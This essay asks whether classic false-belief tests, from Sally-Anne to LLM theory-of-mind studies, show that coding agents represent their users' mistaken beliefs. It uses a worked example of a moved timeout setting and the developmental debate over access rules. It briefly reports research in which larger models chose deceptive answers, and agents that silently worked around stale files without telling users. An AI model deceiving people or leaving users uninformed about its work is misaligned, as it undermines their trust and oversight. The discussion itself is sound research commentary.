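# Do false-belief tests show whether a coding agent models its user's beliefs?

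## The false-belief test and the coding agent

A false-belief test is a task in which the right answer depends on what a person wrongly believes rather than on the facts. Developmental psychologists built the first ones in the 1980s to study children's theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and wants to others and to predict behaviour from them. Researchers now also give such tests to language models. Some of these models work as coding agents, which read, edit and run code through tools to carry out a user's request. Users are often wrong about their own code. An agent could represent what the user believes and take the mistake into account, or it could just produce the edit that the instruction calls for. A test made for four-year-olds may not show which of these an agent is doing.

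### The two classic tests

The best-known version of the false-belief test is a short scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still thinks the marble is there. A child who points to the box has given a reality-based answer, predicting what Sally will do from where the marble is instead of where she believes it is.

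Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced the Sally-Anne test in 1985 as a simpler form of a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had published in 1983. In the original test, children aged three to nine followed sketches in which an object moved to a new place while its owner was away (the abstract appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*). Psychologists call tests of this kind change-of-location or unexpected-transfer tests.

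The test gives Sally a false belief so that a child who considers what she believes will answer differently from one who only considers where the marble is. If Sally had watched Anne move the marble, both children would name the same place and be right.

A child can also fail because the story was hard to follow. Experimenters therefore ask two control questions, described in *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*: where the object was in the beginning (memory) and where it is now (reality). The child gets credit for the test question only if they answer both correctly, which screens out children who lost track of the marble. A child can still say "basket" for a bad reason, such as always naming the first place in the story. To detect this, researchers use a true-belief control, a matched task in which the person's belief is correct. If Sally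 stays and watches the move, a child who always names the first place will get it wrong.

The unexpected-contents test goes back to *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987). A child sees a familiar sweet box, says what must be in it, and opens it to find something else. In the wording from *The medium helps the message*, the experimenter then closes the box and asks what the child had thought was inside, and what a friend who has not looked will think.

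### How a coding agent works

A coding agent runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent, Codex. Software on the user's machine combines the user's instruction with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of this to a language model as a prompt. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool call. The message may be a report ("I added the file you asked for") or a question, but the main product is often the edited code.

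Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, put the same loop into symbols. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, which may be a user's message, the contents of a file or the output of a test. It then takes an action aₜ, such as an edit or a command, according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The context cₜ is the record of the session up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In this notation, the agent observes messages and files but never the user's beliefs. Anything it represents about those beliefs has to come from these observations and from what the model learned in training.

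The model only turns text into more text. The scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and stored memory, does everything else and largely determines what the agent can find out. (Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, calls the scaffold a "harness".) According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can open the project's files, run any command the user could run, and see the recent history in git, which developers use to record their changes. If a file changes on disk after the agent has read it, the scaffold adds a note about the change to the context. The context can hold only a limited amount of text, so when a session grows too long, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, and detailed instructions from early on can be lost.

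Each new session starts with an empty conversation, and only stored memory carries over. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's memory consists of files of standing instructions that users write and notes that the agent writes from the user's "corrections and preferences". Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it can retain stable preferences, recurring workflows, the technologies in use, project conventions and known pitfalls. Codex keeps these notes as local files in the user's home directory, so what it stored while working for one developer would not normally reach a colleague's machine.

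### Goal, preference and belief

A user model, as the term is used here, is information about a particular user that changes what the agent does. It can be held in the agent's activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs) or in stored files. The information may concern the user's goals, preferences or beliefs. A goal is something the user wants to bring about, and a preference is a leaning towards one way of getting there over another. A belief is what the user thinks is the case, and it is the only one of the three that can be true or false.

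A developer asks a coding agent for a program that collects prices from a website. Her goal is a list of prices, and she may prefer one code library over another. She also believes that the website still publishes its prices at the address she gave. If the site has moved, the agent could not tell that she is mistaken from even a perfect record of her goals and preferences.

Much of the work on user modelling stops at goals and preferences. In *ToM-SWE* (short for theory of mind in software engineering), Zhou and colleagues pair a coding agent with a second agent that models the user's mental state from past sessions. They define that state as "including goals, preferences, and intentions", which does not mention the user's beliefs about the code. The simulated users in their benchmark are built from 15 developer profiles, which record things like how talkative a developer is and how they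 like to write tests. With the second agent's help, the coding agent completed 59.7% of the tasks, against 18.1% for a standard agent without it. The gain is useful, but it could come from a record of stable habits, which, unlike beliefs about the code, do not become false when somebody else edits a file.

An assistant that explains unfamiliar code inside the developer's editor comes closer. *TARS* (2026) presents it as a theory-of-mind agent, meant to follow what the developer understands and does not yet know. But not knowing something differs from being wrong about it. A developer who doesn't know where a setting is will probably ask, while one who is sure of the wrong place will send the agent there.

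### Mia and the timeout

Suppose Mia keeps her program's timeout, the number of seconds it waits for a reply before giving up, in a file called config.py. While she is away, her colleague Omar has the agent move the setting to a new file, settings.toml. The program now reads the timeout from settings.toml and no longer reads config.py, which still contains the old line. Mia returns, opens a new session and writes, "Raise the timeout to 60 seconds in config.py."

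This is Sally's situation. The timeout is the marble, config.py is the basket, settings.toml is the box, and Omar has moved the timeout as Anne moved the marble. Users' mistaken beliefs also reach agents in ordinary requests. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agent errors, notes that people who report software bugs often add their own theory of the cause, and that agents are frequently misled when the theory is wrong.

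Mia's case differs from Sally's in two ways. First, the child sees or hears that Sally left the room, but nobody tells the agent that Mia was away. It would have to infer this from the git history, which shows Omar's name and the date of his change, and from the wording of Mia's request. The wording is weak evidence. Mia may be wrong about the file, but she may also know about the move and have typed the old name out of habit, or want config.py back in use. Second, the child only has to answer a question about Sally's belief by saying where she will look, while the agent has to decide what to do about the timeout in light of Mia's belief, and there is more than one sensible choice.

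The agent could edit config.py. The edit goes through without an error, but the program still times out. This looks like literal editing, which means making the change the instruction's wording calls for without using what the user believes. But an agent that had never opened settings.toml would make the same edit, and so would one that had found Omar's change, represented Mia's mistake, and obeyed the wording anyway. Agents do sometimes carry out a misguided instruction when the relevant facts are already in their context. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users of various kinds and recorded how coding agents dealt with them. In one conversation, the simulated developer asked the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to renumber the weekdays in an existing function so that Monday came first. The model's written reasoning included the fact that all four database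 systems involved counted from Sunday, but it made the change anyway. One message later, the simulated developer withdrew the request because it would break everything that relied on the old numbering.

Alternatively, the agent could change settings.toml and not mention it. Mia gets her 60 seconds but keeps her false belief, so the next time she opens config.py she will find the old number and wonder what happened. The agent could do this without modeling Mia's beliefs, by searching for "timeout" and checking which file the program loads. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behavior in real projects whose standing instructions for agents still named a file or folder that had since moved. In two of the three cases, agents went to the old path and then generally found the right one within a few calls, mostly by searching. They told the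 user mainly when the problem had interfered with checking their own fix, and they never corrected the instructions. These agents were working around an outdated file, which has no beliefs to model. The problem in Mia's case is also harder to notice, because a missing folder usually produces an error and an edit to a file the program doesn't load does not.

Most people would want the agent to change settings.toml and tell Mia that the setting has moved. Deng and colleagues recorded a similar case, in which another simulated developer wrongly wrote that the existing weekday function already counted from Monday. Claude Opus 5 built what the developer wanted and opened its reply with a correction, and the developer admitted the mistake. This is better evidence than a silent edit, because the correction addressed the user's specific error. It is still not decisive, because the model could have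 found the conflict by comparing the user's message with the code, without representing a person who holds a belief. Agents also end every turn with a message about their work, and "I changed settings.toml, since the program no longer reads config.py" is a normal line in such a message. An agent might write it even to Omar, who already knows about the move.

Finally, the agent could ask Mia which file she means. It might ask because it has considered that she may be mistaken, or only because it found two timeout settings and had no rule for choosing between them. In the same simulated conversations, Claude Opus 5 asked the user for input on 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, so we can infer little about what prompted a single question from Claude Opus 5. The question also may not come from the model, because Claude Code has a manual mode in which the agent asks for permission before every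 file edit.

How the agent handles the timeout depends on how much it found out about the two files, what it represents about Mia, if anything, and how it treats an instruction that conflicts with the code. One response is not enough to determine all three. An agent that accurately represents Mia's belief could give any of the four responses, and so could an agent that does not represent it, if it had the right habits and searched thoroughly enough.

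People who accept false-belief tests as evidence hold that an agent that passes them is attributing beliefs. In this case, the agent would represent that Mia thinks the timeout is in config.py, whether or not it is. Others hold that simpler rules explain the pass, especially the access rule, "anyone who did not see it will get it wrong", which needs no concept of belief. Still others doubt that there is anything definite to find, because an agent's beliefs are not identifiable, meaning that rival hypotheses about them fit the available evidence equally well.

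## The view that passing the test shows an understanding of belief

The false-belief test came out of a dispute about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in an article that asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe another's mental states directly, and anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour.

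### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videos of a human actor in a cage who was trying to get bananas beyond his reach. They froze each video near the end and offered her two photographs, one showing a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. The trainer left the room while she chose, so that he could not give the answer away. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on a problem in which the actor first had to lift cement blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted and had assumed he knew how to get it. They accepted this experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah had been reaching for things and climbing on things all her life, so she may have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it.

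The journal printed replies by three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, was among those who objected that an animal can predict behaviour correctly without thinking about beliefs. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, give the example of an animal that knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal looking for food. It may expect the other animal to go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Predicting from the other animal's belief gives a different result from predicting from the facts only when that belief is false, as Sally's is.

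*Three decades of False Belief Task* (Balmaceda, 2016) quotes a test that Harman proposed for chimpanzees. One chimpanzee watches another see a banana go into an opaque container. While the second chimpanzee is distracted, the experimenter moves the banana to a similar container nearby. Harman argued that the first chimpanzee has a conception of belief if it expects the second to search the original container.

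Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, argued from simplicity that such a result can count as evidence of beliefs about beliefs, even though the chimpanzee might have worked out the other's behaviour some other way. An experimenter can keep varying what the actor misses. For example, someone turns a key while he is looking away, or removes a box from behind a screen. An animal that still predicted his behaviour would need a "dauntingly complex" set of rules if the rules mentioned only behaviour, while a few hypotheses about what he believes would cover every case. On this argument, a single pass is weak evidence, and the evidence gets stronger as the animal passes in more varied situations.

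Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, but none that they understand false beliefs. Eye-tracking studies of apes gave more positive results. In *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, Kano et al. (2019) showed apes a video in which an actor went behind an unfamiliar barrier while someone moved an object and then took it away. Only the apes that had learned from their own experience that the barrier was opaque looked ahead to the place where the actor would mistakenly search. All the apes saw the same video, so the actor's visible behaviour can't explain the difference between them.

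### The evidence from children

Wimmer and Perner credited all three philosophers with the idea and turned it into a children's story. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it while he is away. In their first experiment, 36 Austrian children watched cardboard figures act this out. According to the abstract on PsychTable, none of the three-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten where the object was at first.

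The stories then continued with a follow-up question that is arguably better evidence than the famous one about where Maxi will look. In one ending, Maxi's brother wants the chocolate too, and Maxi sets out to mislead him. In another, Maxi wants to tell his grandfather the truth. To predict what Maxi will say, the child has to combine what Maxi believes with what he wants. Maxi will mislead his brother by naming the second place, not knowing that the chocolate is really there, and he will try to help his grandfather by naming the first. Children who had correctly said where Maxi would look also got these questions right 85% of the time, whatever their age. A child who always named the first place would have been wrong about the brother.

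Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, gave the Sally-Anne test to 61 children. Of the 27 typically developing preschoolers, whose average age was just under four and a half, 85% passed on both trials. So did 86% of the 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of the 20 autistic children. Every child answered the memory and reality questions correctly. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, on both verbal and non-verbal scales, so low general ability does not explain their result. On the second trial the experimenter moved the marble to his or her own pocket, which gave the children a third place to point to. The 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location both times. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these children could not represent mental states.

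A test that less able children pass and more able children fail seems to measure something more specific than general intelligence. But Bloom and German point out that typical three-year-olds also fail, even though they talk, pretend and deal with other people very differently from older autistic children. A failure can therefore have several causes, including difficulty following the story. Although their paper's title calls for abandoning the test as a measure of theory of mind, they still treat a pass as informative, writing that "it would be big news" if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee could pass.

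By the 1990s, some researchers had reported that three-year-olds could pass simpler versions of the false-belief test, and others that plenty of five-year-olds failed the usual ones. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies with 591 conditions, where a condition is one group of children taking one version of the test. Its main age curve used 362 conditions that asked about somebody else's belief. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and from about 48 months they did reliably better than chance.

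To measure the effect of age, Wellman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where p is the proportion of answers that are correct:

ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds of a child answering correctly were multiplied by 2.94 with each year of age. The odds were even at 44 months, so at 56 months they were 2.94 to 1, or a 74.6% chance of a correct answer. It made no significant difference whether the experimenter used puppets or real people, or asked where the person would look or what they would think. Presenting the move as a trick on the absent person helped children at every age, but their performance still improved as they got older.

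Children of about 41 months and under score below the 50% that guessing between two places would give, so they are consistently giving the reality-based answer. Between three and four and a half, children switch from one systematic answer to the other, which Wellman and colleagues interpret as a real change in how children understand the mind. Their analysis is strong evidence against the idea that younger children already understand false beliefs and only find the tests confusing. It is much weaker evidence about what the older children have learned, because children who picked up the access rule at four would produce the same curve.

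### Metarepresentation

Josef Perner gives the most developed account of what children who pass the test have learned. He holds that they acquire metarepresentation, the ability to think about a representation as a representation. The child knows that the marble is in the box, and also thinks of Sally as representing it in the basket.

A desire is easier for a child to understand than a false belief. If Sally wants her marble, the child can think of this as a link between Sally and a real marble. The child can't think of Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket this way, because there is no marble in the basket. Instead, the child has to understand that Sally represents the world in a way that can differ from how it is. On Perner's theory, as Bloom and German summarise it, two- and three-year-olds can connect people with situations but do not yet grasp that a belief can misrepresent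 a situation. They learn this as part of a broader concept of representation, which also applies to things other than minds.

If Perner is right, children should start to pass tasks that depend on the same concept at about the same age, even when the tasks look quite different. There is good evidence that this happens with some tasks. Wellman and colleagues compared 118 conditions about another person's false belief with 117 in which children had to report their own earlier mistake, such as thinking that a sweets box contained sweets when it held something else. Performance improved with age in nearly the same way on both. It is odd that young children fail to report something they said a minute ago, unless they lack the idea of having been wrong. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) cites further studies in which children who pass the false-belief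 test also tend to pass other tasks about misrepresentation. Some of these tasks involve a signpost that points to the wrong place. The access rule makes this correlation hard to explain, since a signpost never sees anything.

Children could still start passing at the same age simply because, around four, they become able to set aside whatever is in plain view. In an experiment that Bloom and German describe, a marble lies in a box behind a screen. The experimenter puts a copy of the scene in front of the screen and moves the marble in the copy. Three-year-olds are bad at saying where the marble behind the screen is, although the question is not about anyone's belief. However, autistic children who fail the false-belief test tend to pass the screen task, so passing the false-belief test must require something more.

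They also tend to pass a version with an outdated photograph. Perner's theory is compatible with this result, even though a photograph is a representation too. An old photograph correctly shows the scene as it was when somebody took it, so a child can interpret it without any idea of misrepresentation. Sally's belief, by contrast, is about where the marble is now, and it is wrong.

### The same argument for language models

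Two studies from 2024 made the parallel case for language models. Both tested GPT-4, which is now an old model, so their scores are out of date, but their designs still show what a convincing pass involves.

Michal Kosinski gave eleven models 40 false-belief tasks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks from scratch, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and the same four with the key details swapped. A model got credit only for answering all eight correctly, which guessing between two answers would achieve at most once in 256 tries. A model that always named the original place would fail the controls, and one that always gave the reality-based answer would fail the false-belief story. GPT-4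 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The best earlier models solved 20%, and the oldest solved none.

James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without knowing a relevant fact. A follow-up found that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker did not know but tended not to commit to a conclusion. A coding agent might likewise infer a user's mistake and still say nothing about it. Critics replied that many of the study's tasks came from published work that was probably in GPT-4's training data.

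Leading models now routinely pass the classic tests, and some researchers have moved on to questions about nested mental states, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes that Carol knows. Premack and Woodruff had remarked that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. In 2025 Winnie Street and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached adult level on such questions overall, and beat adults on those with six levels. Researchers have also tested models on deception, which, when deliberate, means trying to give someone a false belief. Keller and Eisenmann report that in experiments by Thilo Hagendorff (2024), larger models such as GPT-4 could choose a deceptive answer, for instance when a burglar asked where something valuable was, a rough counterpart to Maxi and his brother.

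People who accept these results as evidence can argue that if a pattern of answers persuades us that a five-year-old understands beliefs, we need a reason to treat the same pattern differently when it comes from a model. The usual reason is that models only learn to predict the next word. Keller and Eisenmann reject this as a misunderstanding of training, because a simple objective does not limit a system to simple methods. Stories are full of people who act on mistaken beliefs, and a model that kept track of what each character believed would predict those stories better.

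That makes belief attribution in language models plausible, but it doesn't show that training produced it. Bennett's simplicity argument is also weaker for language models than it was for Sarah. A chimpanzee is unlikely to have a ready-made answer for a scene it has never encountered, so a simple explanation is attractive. A language model has learned from an enormous number of stories and might easily store a set of rules that would be absurdly long for a chimpanzee, so much depends on whether models still pass when researchers change the stories.

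### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference from a pass to an understanding of belief has four premises and a conclusion.

1. In a false-belief test the right answer follows what a person believes and differs from how things are, so a reality-based answer is wrong.
2. The child or model gives the right answer across many different stories, and also gets the control questions and true-belief controls right.
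3. Nothing simpler than representing the person's belief would produce this whole pattern of answers. (People who think that simpler rules explain the pass deny this.)
4. There is a fact about what the child or model represents, and the available evidence can settle it. (People who think that an agent's beliefs are not identifiable deny this.)
5. Therefore the child or model attributes beliefs.

For children, even the second premise is disputed, because many four- to six-year-olds who pass the false-belief test fail control tasks in which the character's belief is true. But Schidelko and Rakoczy, who tested 165 children, attribute these failures to confusing questions.

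The argument is easy to apply to a coding agent at first. A researcher tells the agent about Mia, Omar and the timeout, and asks which file Mia will open to check the setting. The right answer is config.py. In the true-belief control, Mia read and approved Omar's change before she went away, so the right answer is settings.toml. If the agent gets this pair right, and many other pairs with different details, the five steps apply to it as they do to a child.

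They lead only to the conclusion that the agent attributes a belief to Mia when someone asks about her. Mia herself will never ask the agent what she believes. She will ask for a longer timeout. So the case for coding agents needs one more premise:

6. An agent that represents people's beliefs when answering questions about them also does so, without prompting, for the user whose code it is editing.

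The first five steps do not support this premise. Someone could accept everything Perner says about children and everything Kosinski's results suggest about GPT-4 and still doubt the premise.

Bennett's criticism of the experiments with Sarah explains why the premise is hard to check. We can infer what someone thinks from what they do only if we assume something about what they want, and we can infer what they want only if we assume something about what they think. Mia's request is therefore only weak evidence of a mistake, because she may want config.py back in use. A researcher has the same difficulty interpreting the agent's actions. What an edit to config.py shows about the agent's beliefs depends on whether the agent was trying to follow the wording of the request or to get Mia her 60 seconds.

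Bennett suggested replacing the photograph choices with situations in which Sarah's own best move would depend on what another individual was about to do. Her prediction would then show in how she pursued her own goals. For a coding agent, that would mean a task in which the best edit depends on what Mia will do next because of her mistake. For example, she might be about to delete settings.toml because she thinks nothing uses it.

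## The view that simpler rules are enough to pass

William Fabricius, a developmental psychologist at Arizona State University, rejects the third premise of that argument. He thinks something simpler than representing a belief produces the right answers. On his account, most children who pass the false-belief test at four or five rely on a shortcut about who can see what, and don't understand beliefs, true or false, until they are at least six or seven.

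### Two ways to answer without the concept of belief

One simple rule is to give the reality-based answer, that Sally will go to the box because the marble is there. A child who always answers this way fails the false-belief test but passes every true-belief control.

The other way is the access rule. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, split it into two parts:

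1. Someone who sees a thing knows about it, and someone who doesn't see it doesn't know.
2. Someone who knows acts correctly, and someone who doesn't know acts incorrectly.

When Sally comes back, the child reasons that she can't see the marble in the box, so she doesn't know it is there and will go to the wrong place. The only other place is the basket, so the child says "basket" without considering what Sally believes, or even where she left the marble.

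The second part of the rule is wrong about people, because someone who doesn't know where a marble is might guess and be right half the time. Fabricius and colleagues argue that young children can't make sense of guessing, because they would have to think of Sally as imagining the marble in each of two places. They also argue that these children don't credit people with memory. The children think a person knows something only while in touch with the situation, so when someone leaves and comes back, they start again from what that person can see now.

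The access rule can give the wrong answer when Sally's belief is true. Suppose she watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, leaves for a minute and returns. She knows where the marble is, but a child using the rule treats her return as a new situation. Because the closed box hides the marble from her, the child expects her to look in the basket. If she never leaves, the child has no new situation to consider and keeps the earlier conclusion that she saw the move and will look in the right place.

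| How the child answers | False belief: Sally misses the move | True belief: Sally watches and stays | True belief: Sally watches, leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality-based answer | Box (wrong) | Box (right) | Box (right) |
| Access rule | Basket (right) | Box (right) | Basket (wrong) |
| Belief attribution | Basket (right) | Box (right) | Box (right) |

The access rule and belief attribution predict different answers only in the last column. A child who uses the rule will still pass a true-belief control in which Sally stays in the room.

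The rule also gives the right answer in the unexpected-contents test. A friend who has not looked into the sweet box doesn't know there is a pencil inside, so the friend will be wrong, and "sweets" is the only wrong answer available. The same reasoning works for questions about nested beliefs. In one story, John has not heard that Mary knows the ice-cream van will be at the school, so he will be wrong about where she is going, and the only wrong answer available is the playground.

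Wimmer and Perner's follow-up question, about what Maxi will tell his brother and his grandfather, does not rule out the access rule either. A child who thinks only that Maxi doesn't know, and that whatever he tries will go wrong, expects him to fail to mislead his brother and to fail to help his grandfather, and both answers are correct.

### Older children do worse

If Fabricius is right, children should start failing the easier true-belief controls just as they start passing false-belief tests. Three-year-olds should pass the controls by giving reality-based answers, four- and five-year-olds should fail them by using the access rule, and older children should pass again because they understand beliefs. Correct answers plotted against age should therefore form a U-shaped curve. In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues (2010) tested this prediction in three studies with 188 children,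 and the first showed the U-shaped curve on two different true-belief tests.

In one of their tests, a child finds a pencil in a bag of sweets, then watches the experimenter take it out and fill the bag with real sweets. Someone who hasn't looked inside will think the bag contains sweets, and will be right. Yet five-year-olds tended to say that the newcomer would answer "a pencil". A child who thinks that people who haven't looked must be wrong would say this, but it is hard to see why a child who understood that people form beliefs from labels would. According to Monograph Matters' *Perceptual Access Reasoning* (2021), a commentary on the theory, none of the traditional accounts of how children come to understand minds predicts the U-shaped pattern.

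Fabricius and colleagues later pooled the published true-belief tests in which an object changes place, covering 76 groups and 1,324 children. Three-year-olds were right 87% of the time, four-year-olds 76%, five-year-olds 53%, and children six and over 71%. A dip to 53% is hardly systematic failure, but the groups took quite different tests. For 41 of them, the researchers judged that the procedure does not trigger the access rule, for example because the experimenter had just reminded the child that the person saw the move. Age made no difference in those groups, while in the other 35 accuracy fell and then rose with age.

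Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), who are on the other side of the dispute, found a much deeper dip. They gave a true-belief test to 9 to 14 children at each age. At age three, 67% of the answers were right, compared with 21% at four, 15% at six and 83% at ten. The person in the story never left after seeing the move, so according to the middle column of the table, a child using the access rule should have passed. Fabricius and colleagues attribute the failures to the word "first" in the experimenter's question. Asking where the person would look *first* hints that the first search will fail, and they suggest that this hint triggers the access rule.

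In an experiment by Rai and Mitchell (2004), five-year-olds' success on a true-belief test fell from about 85% to 25% when the question asked where the person would look "first". This result supports the view that the questions confuse children at least as well as it supports the access rule. It also makes the access rule harder to define, because the rule now applies to some people who never lost sight of anything.

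Fabricius's case also draws on tests that try to detect the access rule by adding a third place, where the marble has never been. A child using the rule can work out only that Sally will be wrong, and now has two wrong places to choose from. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* (Pesch, Semenov and Carlson, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which 65% of five-year-olds failed with three options, compared with 36% on the usual test. Another team found that children did well with three options, and blamed the earlier failures on a confusing series of yes-or-no questions.

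Pesch and colleagues then tested 85 four- and five-year-olds with open questions, and the children still did worse than on the usual test. But performance on the contents version with three options was related to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Some children may lose track when there is more to remember.

Fabricius and colleagues used an arguably better test, asking children about people who had no belief about where an object was. An adult would expect such a person to guess, but most of the children predicted that the person would get it wrong, just as they did for someone with a false belief. Similarly, children who understand that Little Red Riding Hood doesn't know about the wolf may still say that she feels afraid at her grandmother's door. They seem not to consider that she thinks her grandmother is inside.

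### Odd questions

Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues at the University of Göttingen accept that the curve is real. They think that four-year-olds do understand beliefs, but that true-belief questions confuse them because the questions are strange. For example, an adult asks a child where Sally thinks the marble is, when both of them have just watched her see it go into the box.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, compare this to a case where three people are looking at a cat and one asks another what the third believes it is. The person asked might start to wonder whether it is a robot cat. We normally ask what somebody thinks only when they could be mistaken, so a child who understands this may look for a mistake and settle on the basket. Three-year-olds take the question literally and get it right. On this view, older children fail because they know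 more about minds and conversation.

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tried to remove the oddness in seven experiments, with mixed results. In one, they asked the child no questions. A helper saw a sticker being hidden in one of two identical boxes. The experimenter then swapped the boxes, either in front of her or behind her back, and she pointed to one of them. The child then had to find the sticker. Children of every age from four to seven did better than chance when the helper had seen the swap, but they could do that by going wherever she pointed. Only the seven-year-olds beat chance when she had missed the swap, so the experiment is weak evidence that younger children understand beliefs.

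Some of the other experiments are more informative. Children who failed true-belief questions had no trouble with matching questions about a camera and an up-to-date photograph, so the form of the story did not cause their failures. Warning children that some of the questions were meant for babies helped under some conditions. It did not help to have the questions asked by someone who really didn't know the answer, or to use a story in which the character's belief changed over time.

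Results like these make it hard to refute the Göttingen account, which holds that children have an ability that something is masking. A change to the test that helps children pass supports the account, but one that doesn't help may only have left another source of confusion in place. Fabricius (2022), in *Three Perspectives on PAR*, argues that a rival explanation must fit the results of all his tests at least as well as the access rule does. Even if one did, he adds, the usual false-belief test would still not distinguish the access rule from an understanding of belief, and the standard view would be "unchallenged, but unsupported".

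### The cat and the cow

Schidelko and Rakoczy designed their 2025 experiment to test the two explanations against each other. The 165 children, aged four to seven, first took an ordinary false-belief test. Then they watched cartoons in which a cat sees a flower go into one box and later move to another. Each child saw one of four versions, which combined two changes.

The first change concerned the access rule. In half the versions, the cat left after the move and came back, and the experimenter asked where she would look first, without reminding the child what the cat had seen. In the others, the cat stayed, and the experimenter gave the reminder and left "first" out of the question. The second change concerned the oddness of the question. Half the versions added a cow who had missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both animals. Asking what the cat will do makes sense when the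 story includes a mistaken cow.

The main analysis used the 117 children who had passed the false-belief test at the start. With the cat alone and everything in place to trigger the access rule, they got only 20% of the true-belief questions right. Either change was enough to raise their scores above chance. Each side could cite one of these effects as support, so this part of the experiment did little to settle the dispute.

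They can be told apart in the version where the cat leaves and returns and the cow is also in the story. Neither animal can see the flower when the child answers. A child using the access rule will predict that both animals choose the wrong box, which is correct only for the cow. A child who gives reality-based answers will send both to the second box, which is correct only for the cat. Neither way of answering gets both questions right, yet children did so more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Those who were right about one animal also tended to be right about the other.

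Fabricius replied in 2026 with a reanalysis of the published data. He pointed out that some of the children were as old as seven and a half, so the good average could come from the oldest, who also understand beliefs according to his theory. He found that only the seven-and-a-half-year-olds, with a mean score of 0.90, had performed as Rakoczy's account predicts. The four-and-a-half-year-olds averaged 0.55, no better than chance.

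In October, Rakoczy and Schidelko objected in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that he had included children who failed the false-belief test at the start. They argued that these children should be left out, because the puzzle is why children who pass that test go on to fail true-belief controls. Among children who had passed, they found no effect of age, and every age group got at least 75% right. The objection is slightly awkward for them, because their own 2025 analysis of how children answered the two questions together had also included children who failed.

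They also acknowledge that their analysis of this version was exploratory, since the plan they registered before collecting the data did not make clear why this version could settle the question. The children were split about equally among four versions and four ages, so only about ten four-year-olds can have seen the decisive version, and some of them had failed the first test. The result counts against the access rule as an explanation of what all these children were doing, because the rule can't predict that the cat and the cow will go to different boxes. But it is weak evidence about four-year-olds in particular, and a larger study with this comparison planned in advance would be more useful than another round of replies.

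Rakoczy and Schidelko allow for a compromise in which children have the concept of belief by age four but sometimes fall back on the access rule. If so, a child who understands beliefs may still pass a particular false-belief test without using that understanding.

### Povinelli's argument

Even if the results clearly favored Rakoczy's account, they would not rule out a simpler explanation based on the rule "people look for a thing where they last saw it". The cat last saw the flower in the second box and the cow last saw it in the first, so the rule gets both right. It gives the same answers as belief attribution in every column of the table, but refers only to what people saw and where they will go.

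Daniel Povinelli, who studies chimpanzees, argues that we should expect such rules to be available. An ape or a child who attributes a belief to Sally has to infer it from what is observable, such as her putting the marble in the basket and leaving before it was moved, and then use the belief to predict where she will go. But an observer could also learn to make the same prediction directly from those observations, without attributing a belief to her. The argument is general because a rule can start from any pattern of behaviour that an experimenter presents as a sign of belief.

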